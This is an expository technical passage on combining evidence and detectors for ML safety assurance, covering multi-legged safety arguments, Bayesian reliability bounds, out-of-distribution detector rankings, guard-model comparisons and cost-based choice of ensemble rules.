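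Suppose two arguments support the claim that a perception network fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. One rests on tests and the other on proofs about the network. Each has a 10% chance of being unsound, and either one establishes the claim if it is sound. If the two are independent, the probability that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so together they give at least 99% confidence in the claim.

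Now suppose both legs assume that the images used in development resemble those the system will meet, and this assumption has a 5% chance of being false. Each leg still has a total doubt of 10%, so the doubt x that remains when the assumption is true satisfies 0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, which gives x = 5.3%. The chance that both legs are unsound is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 5.3%.

The confidence is now 94.7%, and the doubt is five times what it would be with independent legs. A third leg with the same assumption would reduce the doubt only to about 5.0%, and adding more such legs could not reduce it further. Testing the shared assumption would help more, for example by collecting images from the places where the system will run.

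The TIGARS project, which studied gaps in the assurance of self-driving vehicles, published guidance in 2020 that warns against assuming independence. This warning applies to the lines of evidence in a safety argument as much as to the parts of a vehicle, because proofs, tests and monitors may all depend on one team's labels or on one written definition of failure.

Adding a second leg to a safety argument can lower confidence in the claim, even when all the new leg's evidence is favourable. Littlewood and Wright (2007) found this in some cases when they analysed a simplified two-legged argument in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*. In another plausible case, the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what it was with the first leg alone.

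Passing a test can lower confidence in a system. In a hypothetical case, engineers see a 90% chance that a system is good, a 2% chance that it is bad but the test works, and an 8% chance that a careless team built both a bad system and a test that passes everything. A good system passes the test only half the time, and a bad system passes a working test 10% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is good falls from 90% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.002 + 0.08) = 85%. It falls because a pass is more likely if the test is broken, and a broken test suggests a careless team that also built a bad system.

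### Adding operating data

In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to combine evidence from development with operating data. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires engineers to state how likely every possible failure rate is before they see the system in use, which few could do honestly. The proposed method needs only partial knowledge, which can draw on verification and testing, and calculates the worst result consistent with it.

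In a simple version, the evidence from development gives a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε. The system then handles n inputs without failing, and the engineers want to know how confident they can be that its failure rate is no higher than a less demanding target p. The worst case puts all of the probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

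Suppose proofs and tests justify 90% confidence that the system fails on at most one input in 10,000, and the target is at most one in 1,000. After 3,000 inputs without a failure, confidence that the system meets the target is at least 99.3%, a level above 99% that neither the earlier evidence nor the failure-free inputs would justify alone. If the earlier evidence justified only 50% confidence, this lower bound would be 93.7%.

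Under the worst-case approach, if the earlier evidence supports only the target itself, so that ε equals p, the confidence stays at θ however long the system runs without failing. This is because a system that just meets the target and one that just misses it would produce almost the same record. A single failure, however, drops the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the worst case assumes that a good system almost never fails, which makes any failure overwhelming evidence that the system is bad. Engineers can avoid this drop only by also stating a lowest plausible failure rate.

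Converting proofs into a number such as θ is the weakest step. A proof that small changes to 1,000 test images don't alter how the network classifies them is little evidence of how often it errs on other images, so θ rests largely on judgement. The 3,000 successes, like any test results, may no longer apply if developers retrain the network or conditions change.

*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method developed by a team led by University of York researchers. DeepDECS uses verification results while the system runs. Developers run a classifier on labelled test inputs and apply one or more checks to each answer. For example, they may check whether the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, or whether a verifier can certify that the answer stays the same under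 small changes to the input. They then count the classifier's errors separately for each pattern of check results.

Suppose a robot's classifier is wrong on 1% of test inputs that pass both checks, 8% of those that pass one and 30% of those that pass neither. The controller could have the robot continue when an input passes both checks, slow down when it passes one and wait when it passes neither. DeepDECS puts the measured error rates into a probabilistic model of the whole system, then searches for controllers that meet stated limits on risk and make the best trade-offs between goals such as safety and speed. Its simulated tests covered a robot that has to avoid collisions and a system that keeps drivers attentive.

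This design weights a certified answer by how reliable such answers have been on labelled data, rather than treating a proof as a vote. It doesn't assume that the checks err independently, because the counts already include any overlap in their errors. However, each added check increases the number of patterns, and so the number of labelled examples needed. The guarantee on the controller also applies to the probabilistic model, and carries over to the real robot only if the test inputs resemble those the robot encounters.

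## Why no combination is best for every task

The combinations described so far rarely performed best on every task. A guard model that stopped nearly every attack from one attack search did much worse against another, the ranking of verifiers changed between benchmarks, and combining out-of-distribution scores improved results on some image collections and worsened them on others. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Others would happen even with perfect measurements, because the best rule depends on the task as well as on the detectors.

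### How the task changes the winner

On 10,000 inputs, 100 of them unsafe, combining detectors A, B and C with the OR rule misses 0.6 unsafe inputs and raises 391 false alarms, while a 2-of-3 vote misses 9.8 and raises 5. OR therefore avoids 9.2 misses but raises 386 more false alarms, or about 42 for each miss avoided. OR is the better rule only if a miss is worse than about 42 false alarms.

The AND rule avoids nearly all of the vote's 5 false alarms but adds 39.8 misses, so it is better than the vote only if a miss is less than about 0.12 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true where the alarm itself is dangerous, such as one that shuts down an engine in flight, but most safety teams would never choose AND at these thresholds.

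If D and F are each rule's detection and false-alarm rates and b is the base rate, OR beats the vote when a miss costs more than

((1 − b)/b) · (F_OR − F_vote)/(D_OR − D_vote)

false alarms. The second fraction is 0.424 for these detectors. The first is the number of safe inputs for each unsafe one, which is 99 in this example but 1 on a test set that is half unsafe. On such a test set, OR therefore wins once a miss costs more than about 0.42 false alarms.

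Suppose a miss costs as much as ten false alarms. These are the total costs for 10,000 inputs, counted in false alarms.

| Rule | 1% of inputs unsafe | 50% of inputs unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 298 | 5,100 |
| OR | 397 | 498 |
| 2-of-3 | 103 | 4,902 |
| AND | 496 | 24,800 |

OR clearly does best on the balanced test set, but on the traffic with few unsafe inputs, its cost is almost four times that of the vote and higher than that of A alone. The detectors and their error rates are the same in both columns.

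Other changes to the task move the break-even point too.

| Change to the original example | OR beats the vote if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 42 false alarms |
| Half of the inputs are unsafe | 0.42 |
| 5% of unsafe inputs get past all three detectors | 71 |
| All false-alarm rates are three times as high in use as in testing | 120 |

In the third row, A, B and C still miss 10%, 20% and 30% of unsafe inputs, but all three miss some of the same inputs, and their other misses are independent. OR can't catch the shared misses, so it has less of an advantage over the vote. In the last row, thresholds that worked in testing don't transfer to real traffic, so the vote's false alarms rise from 5 to 43, while OR's rise from 391 to 1,144.

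The classifiers' strengths can also change from task to task. In the example, the vote beats A alone however bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, because it misses fewer unsafe inputs and raises fewer false alarms. If A caught 99% of unsafe inputs on another task and nothing else changed, A alone would beat both the vote and OR whenever a miss was between about 36 and 205 times as bad as a false alarm. In that range, adding B and C would not help under any of these rules.

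Choosing a guard is harder because attackers respond to the choice. Suppose guard X misses 5% of plainly worded attacks and 60% of disguised ones, while guard Y misses 20% of each. If 10% of attacks are disguised, X misses 10.5% of all attacks, about half as many as Y. If more than about 27% are disguised, Y misses fewer. Attackers who notice which prompts get past X have a reason to disguise more of them, which could raise the disguised share above 27% and make Y the better choice.

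### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

People often explain results like these by citing the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. It applies to any procedure that uses a training set to label the remaining inputs. Its simplest form assumes that there are finitely many inputs, the training labels are correct, and every error counts the same. Under these assumptions, any two procedures have the same average error on the remaining inputs when every possible way of labelling those inputs is given equal weight.

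If there are only two labels, safe and unsafe, three remaining inputs can be labelled in eight ways. Each input is unsafe in four of these and safe in the other four, so either answer is wrong half the time. Every procedure for labelling the inputs, including a combination rule, therefore averages 1.5 errors across the eight labellings.

The theorem is consistent with one ensemble being the best choice for every real safety task. Nearly all possible labellings have no pattern that anyone could learn, whereas in real tasks similar inputs usually have the same label. The tasks on which the ensemble does worse than other methods could therefore all be patternless ones that nobody has.

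The theorem also depends on the assumption that all errors count the same. If a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, flagging all three inputs gives an average loss of 1.5, and passing all three gives 15. Flagging everything then has a lower loss than any other procedure on the theorem's average, but that is no reason to use it. Experiments are needed to find out whether any detector or combination does better than the others across a broad range of real tasks.

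### Rankings across datasets

The best evidence comes from out-of-distribution detection, where researchers have run many detectors on the same networks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods on four image benchmarks and found that no single one was best. KNN, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the nearest training images, had an AUROC of 90.6% on images that resembled the small photographs of CIFAR-10. ASH, which removes and rescales some of the network's activations, had 75.3%. On the corresponding test for ImageNet, ASH had the highest AUROC of the methods that work on an already trained network, at 78.2%. KNN had 71.1%, which was lower than the 76.0% from using the network's confidence alone.

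Zhang and colleagues suspect that inconsistent testing in earlier work partly explains the lack of a winner. That may be true of the methods' original papers, but the rankings also reversed within this benchmark, which tested all the methods in a standard way.

A larger reversal appears in newer work. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors built on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. A developer gives CLIP the names of the familiar categories, and the detector flags images that don't seem to match them. Four of the seven work as follows:

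- MaxLogit uses the strength of the best match.
- MCM uses how far the best match stands out from the others.
- Mahalanobis measures how far the image's features lie from those of familiar images.
- NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of words for other things, taken from the WordNet dictionary.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each one missed when it flagged 5% of familiar ones.

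| Familiar images | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 75 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
| Bird species | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images | 61 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 65 | 83 | 39 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | 24 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Paintings | 99 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Average of 16 collections | 51.3 | 55.8 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 collections | 100 | 98 | 96 | 89 |

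Mahalanobis performs best on average, but NegLabel has the best worst-case result. All seven detectors missed more than 80% of unfamiliar images on at least one collection. Some of these misses may not be real errors, because many tests used a shared pool of "unfamiliar" images without removing those that belonged to a familiar category.

The reversals occur because MCM measures how far the best match leads the others, while MaxLogit uses only the best match's score. Suppose one image has match scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 for three categories, and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. MCM gives both images the same score because the lead is the same, but MaxLogit rates the second as more suspicious because its best score is lower. The best score itself is more useful for birds, and the size of the lead is more useful for ImageNet. Satellite images don't clearly match any of their category names,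 so the lead is not very informative and MCM does hardly better than chance.

NegLabel's performance depends on whether its extra words describe the unfamiliar images. The words it chose for CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits overlapped by about 90% with those it chose for ImageNet. With these words, the miss rate was 13 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet but 38 points higher on digits.

Changing the network can also change which detector is best. De la Jara and colleagues repeated the test with two other networks that match images to text, and the best of five detectors changed in 7 of 13 comparisons. Krumpl and colleagues kept the network's design fixed and varied only how it was trained, and found that none of 21 detectors was best for all 56 versions (cited in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training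 Paradigm Shifts*).

There is less evidence on guard models, but it supports the same conclusion. Stepanov and Smechov compared their own guards with eight others on 12 datasets, and say that theirs match or beat the strongest open models on most of the datasets, but not all. They also cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on social-media posts did much worse on conversations between people and chatbots. Comparisons of guard models usually don't set the models to the same false-alarm rate, so some of the differences may come from their thresholds.

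### Methods that win more broadly

Some methods come close to being best on every task. One is outlier exposure, which trains the network on examples of unfamiliar images. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it had the highest AUROC on "near" images, which resemble the familiar ones, in all three settings tested: 94.8% for CIFAR-10, 88.3% for CIFAR-100 and 84.8% for a 200-category version of ImageNet. The training and test images came from different categories but similar collections, which probably helped. But on the "far" images for ImageNet, which are more obviously different, outlier exposure scored 89.0%, slightly below the 90.1% for the network's plain confidence.

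A method can also be a good general choice without often coming first. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that its detector ranked among the top four on only four of six test sets, yet had the second-lowest average error for both near and far images.

Combining detectors can make the choice of initial detector matter less. De la Jara and colleagues add two scores to any existing detector, one for the strength of the best match and one for how far that match stands out. They convert all three scores to percentiles among familiar images and use the most suspicious one, much as Tippett's rule uses the smallest p-value. Across five tasks, this lowered the average miss rate of each of the nine detectors they tried by 9 to 36 points. Among the five detectors that needed neither extra training images nor a dictionary, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3.

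Adding more members does not by itself explain this gain. Pairing MCM with a random score raised the miss rate from 42.6% to 54.1%. A random member uses up part of the false-alarm budget, so the useful detector needs a stricter threshold. With the two informative scores instead, the miss rate fell to 30.5%.

The combination didn't improve results in every case either. In a wider test with three detectors, nine networks and five tasks, it lowered the miss rate in 76 of 135 cases and raised it in 55, once by 16 points. A milder version, which gives two-thirds of the weight to the original detector and one-third to the most suspicious score, improved 110 cases and worsened 14, none by more than about a point. But its average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full version. The researchers chose the milder weights after seeing where the full version failed, so the milder version still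 needs a test on new tasks.

### Choosing a detector automatically

If no detector is best for every task, a developer can try to choose one for each. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for 19 out-of-distribution detectors. The developer supplies a network, its familiar data and a goal, such as catching as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. The tool tries different settings for each detector on one set of blurry images, tests the results on another set, and returns the best option.

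Azeem and colleagues show why the goal matters by testing all but one of the detectors on a network that classifies handwritten digits. These are some of the AUROC figures, in percent, without tuning.

| Unfamiliar images | GradNorm | Energy | MDS on a graphics processor | MDS on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 89 | 65 | 62 | 55 |
| Blurred digits | 88 | 64 | 28 | 54 |
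| Digits with inverted colours | 0 | 21 | 100 | 12 |
| Japanese characters | 84 | 82 | 98 | 53 |

GradNorm was the best detector on noise, but it gave nearly every inverted digit a lower anomaly score than the normal digits. Reversing its score would fix this but lower its AUROC on noise to 11%. A developer who expects both noise and inverted digits needs another detector or a combination.

Monitizer is most useful when developers know what they want to detect. If a camera produces noisy images in bad weather, an engineer can generate such images and tune a detector on them. But the tool has no examples to tune on for a hazard that nobody has foreseen, and a detector chosen for its performance on noise could miss other hazards.

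Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detectors for a new network without using images unfamiliar to it. They measured how tightly a network's internal features cluster by category and how well the clusters line up with its final layer. They then trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to predict from these measurements which of 22 detectors tend to do well. When they applied the model to networks of a different design, ResNet-18, it recommended about eight detectors for each network.

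The measure for each shortlist was the gap between its best detector and the best of all 22. This gap was 55% to 80% smaller than for the strongest fixed choice, a detector called CTM. But a list of eight has eight chances to include a good detector, and someone still has to pick one from it. Compared with random lists of the same size, the gap was 36% smaller for near and intermediate images and 65% smaller for far ones. This improvement held only between these two fairly similar designs. On 47 ImageNet models and on vision transformers, the recommended lists did about as well as random ones.

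### Whether to learn the weights

Developers who combine detectors face the same uncertainty as those who choose one. Equal weights can't overfit, but they give a poor detector as much influence as a good one. Learned weights can correct this, but they can easily overfit a small sample.

Suppose a developer tests detectors A and B on 30 unsafe inputs, and their errors are independent. A's true detection rate is 90% and B's is 80%, but B will catch at least as many of the 30 as A about 18% of the time. A rule learned from such a result could give B too much weight. The more detectors there are, the more likely it is that one will look better than it is by chance.

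Fixed rules differ in performance, so developers who avoid learned weights still have to choose among them. De la Jara and colleagues tested several fixed rules on the same three percentiles for each of five detectors. The miss rate was 35.3% for a plain average, 30.6% for using only the most suspicious score, and 29.6% for Fisher's method. The researchers still chose to use only the most suspicious score, because they wanted one suspicious score to be enough to reject an image. That is reasonable if images with only one suspicious score are the main danger, but it isn't evidence that this rule detects more overall.

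A fixed rule such as Fisher's method is usually the safer starting point when a developer has few unsafe examples. With many examples, the developer can learn weights and check whether they still beat the fixed rule on a kind of unsafe input left out of training. The developer can also move the weights only part of the way from equal to learned, which limits the damage from a misleading sample but gives up some of the gain from a good one.

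### Choosing ensembles by the harm of each error

The examples so far have treated all misses as equally bad. Alpizar Santana (2022), in *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles*, points out that mistaking a 30 km/h speed limit sign for a 130 km/h sign could kill someone, while mistaking it for a 20 km/h sign is much less dangerous. Ordinary training and testing count both errors equally.

Suppose one ensemble classifies 1,000 such signs and misclassifies 2 as 130 km/h and 8 as 20 km/h. Another misclassifies none as 130 km/h but 20 signs as 20 km/h. The first is more accurate, with 10 errors instead of 20. But if misclassifying a sign as 130 km/h is 100 times as harmful as misclassifying it as 20 km/h, the first ensemble causes 208 units of harm and the second causes 20.

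In Alpizar Santana's method, experts estimate how often each kind of object will appear, how much harm each misclassification would do, and how much risk is acceptable. Developers then train extra networks to avoid the errors that carry too much risk. A genetic algorithm searches for ensembles of these and ordinary networks by repeatedly altering and recombining candidates and keeping the better ones. It returns several ensembles with different trade-offs between accuracy and risk, so developers still have to choose among them.

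In the thesis, Alpizar Santana also switches ensembles as a simulated vehicle moves between driving regions, and reports that switching reduced crashes and increased correct actions. This fits the arithmetic above, since the likely objects and the harm of an error can change between regions. The weak point is the experts' estimates. If the experts underrate a rare but serious error, the search may favour an ensemble that makes it more often.

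### What a fair comparison must report

A comparison should include the best single classifier from the combination, with its threshold set as carefully as the combination's. The classifier that scores best on each test set shows how well a perfect choice of one classifier would have done. Developers can't make that choice in advance, so the comparison should also include the classifier that did best on separate data.

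Comparing monitors' detection rates is fair only if their false-alarm rates match. In one of Azeem and colleagues' tests, the Gaussian monitor flagged 29% of both noisy and ordinary digits, so it did no better than chance at detecting noise. Energy flagged 8% of noisy digits and 3% of ordinary ones, so it distinguished the two at least somewhat, but a comparison of detection rates alone would have favored the Gaussian monitor.

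The test should include tasks that were not used to build the system. Zhang and colleagues keep the categories of unfamiliar images used for tuning separate from those used for testing. Comparisons of guard models are often less strict. For example, Stepanov and Smechov trained their guards partly on WildGuard's training data and used WildGuard's test data as one of their benchmarks. The prompts in the two sets may differ, but a good score on that test data is weaker evidence of how a guard will handle new kinds of traffic than a good score on an unrelated collection.

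Researchers should also report how uncertain the ranking is. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier list every detector that is statistically tied for first place. On a measure based on a fixed 95% rate, about four detectors tied for first on average. Repeating a test on other hardware can matter too. When Azeem and colleagues moved MDS to an ordinary processor, its AUROC on inverted digits fell from 100% to 12% because one of its calculations greatly magnified tiny rounding differences.

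Finally, a comparison needs the total cost. If a miss costs m false alarms and running the detectors costs k in the same units, the average cost per input is

b · (1 − D) · m + (1 − b) · F + k.

Guards vary widely in how much computation they need. Stepanov and Smechov's smallest guard typically takes less than 10 milliseconds per input, while many others are language models with billions of parameters. In the original example, replacing A with the 2-of-3 vote prevents 193 false alarms and 0.2 misses per 10,000 inputs. If a miss costs the same as a false alarm, the vote is worth using only if running B and C on all 10,000 inputs costs less than handling about 193 false alarms. Publishing D, F and k separately lets readers enter their own base rate and cost of a miss.
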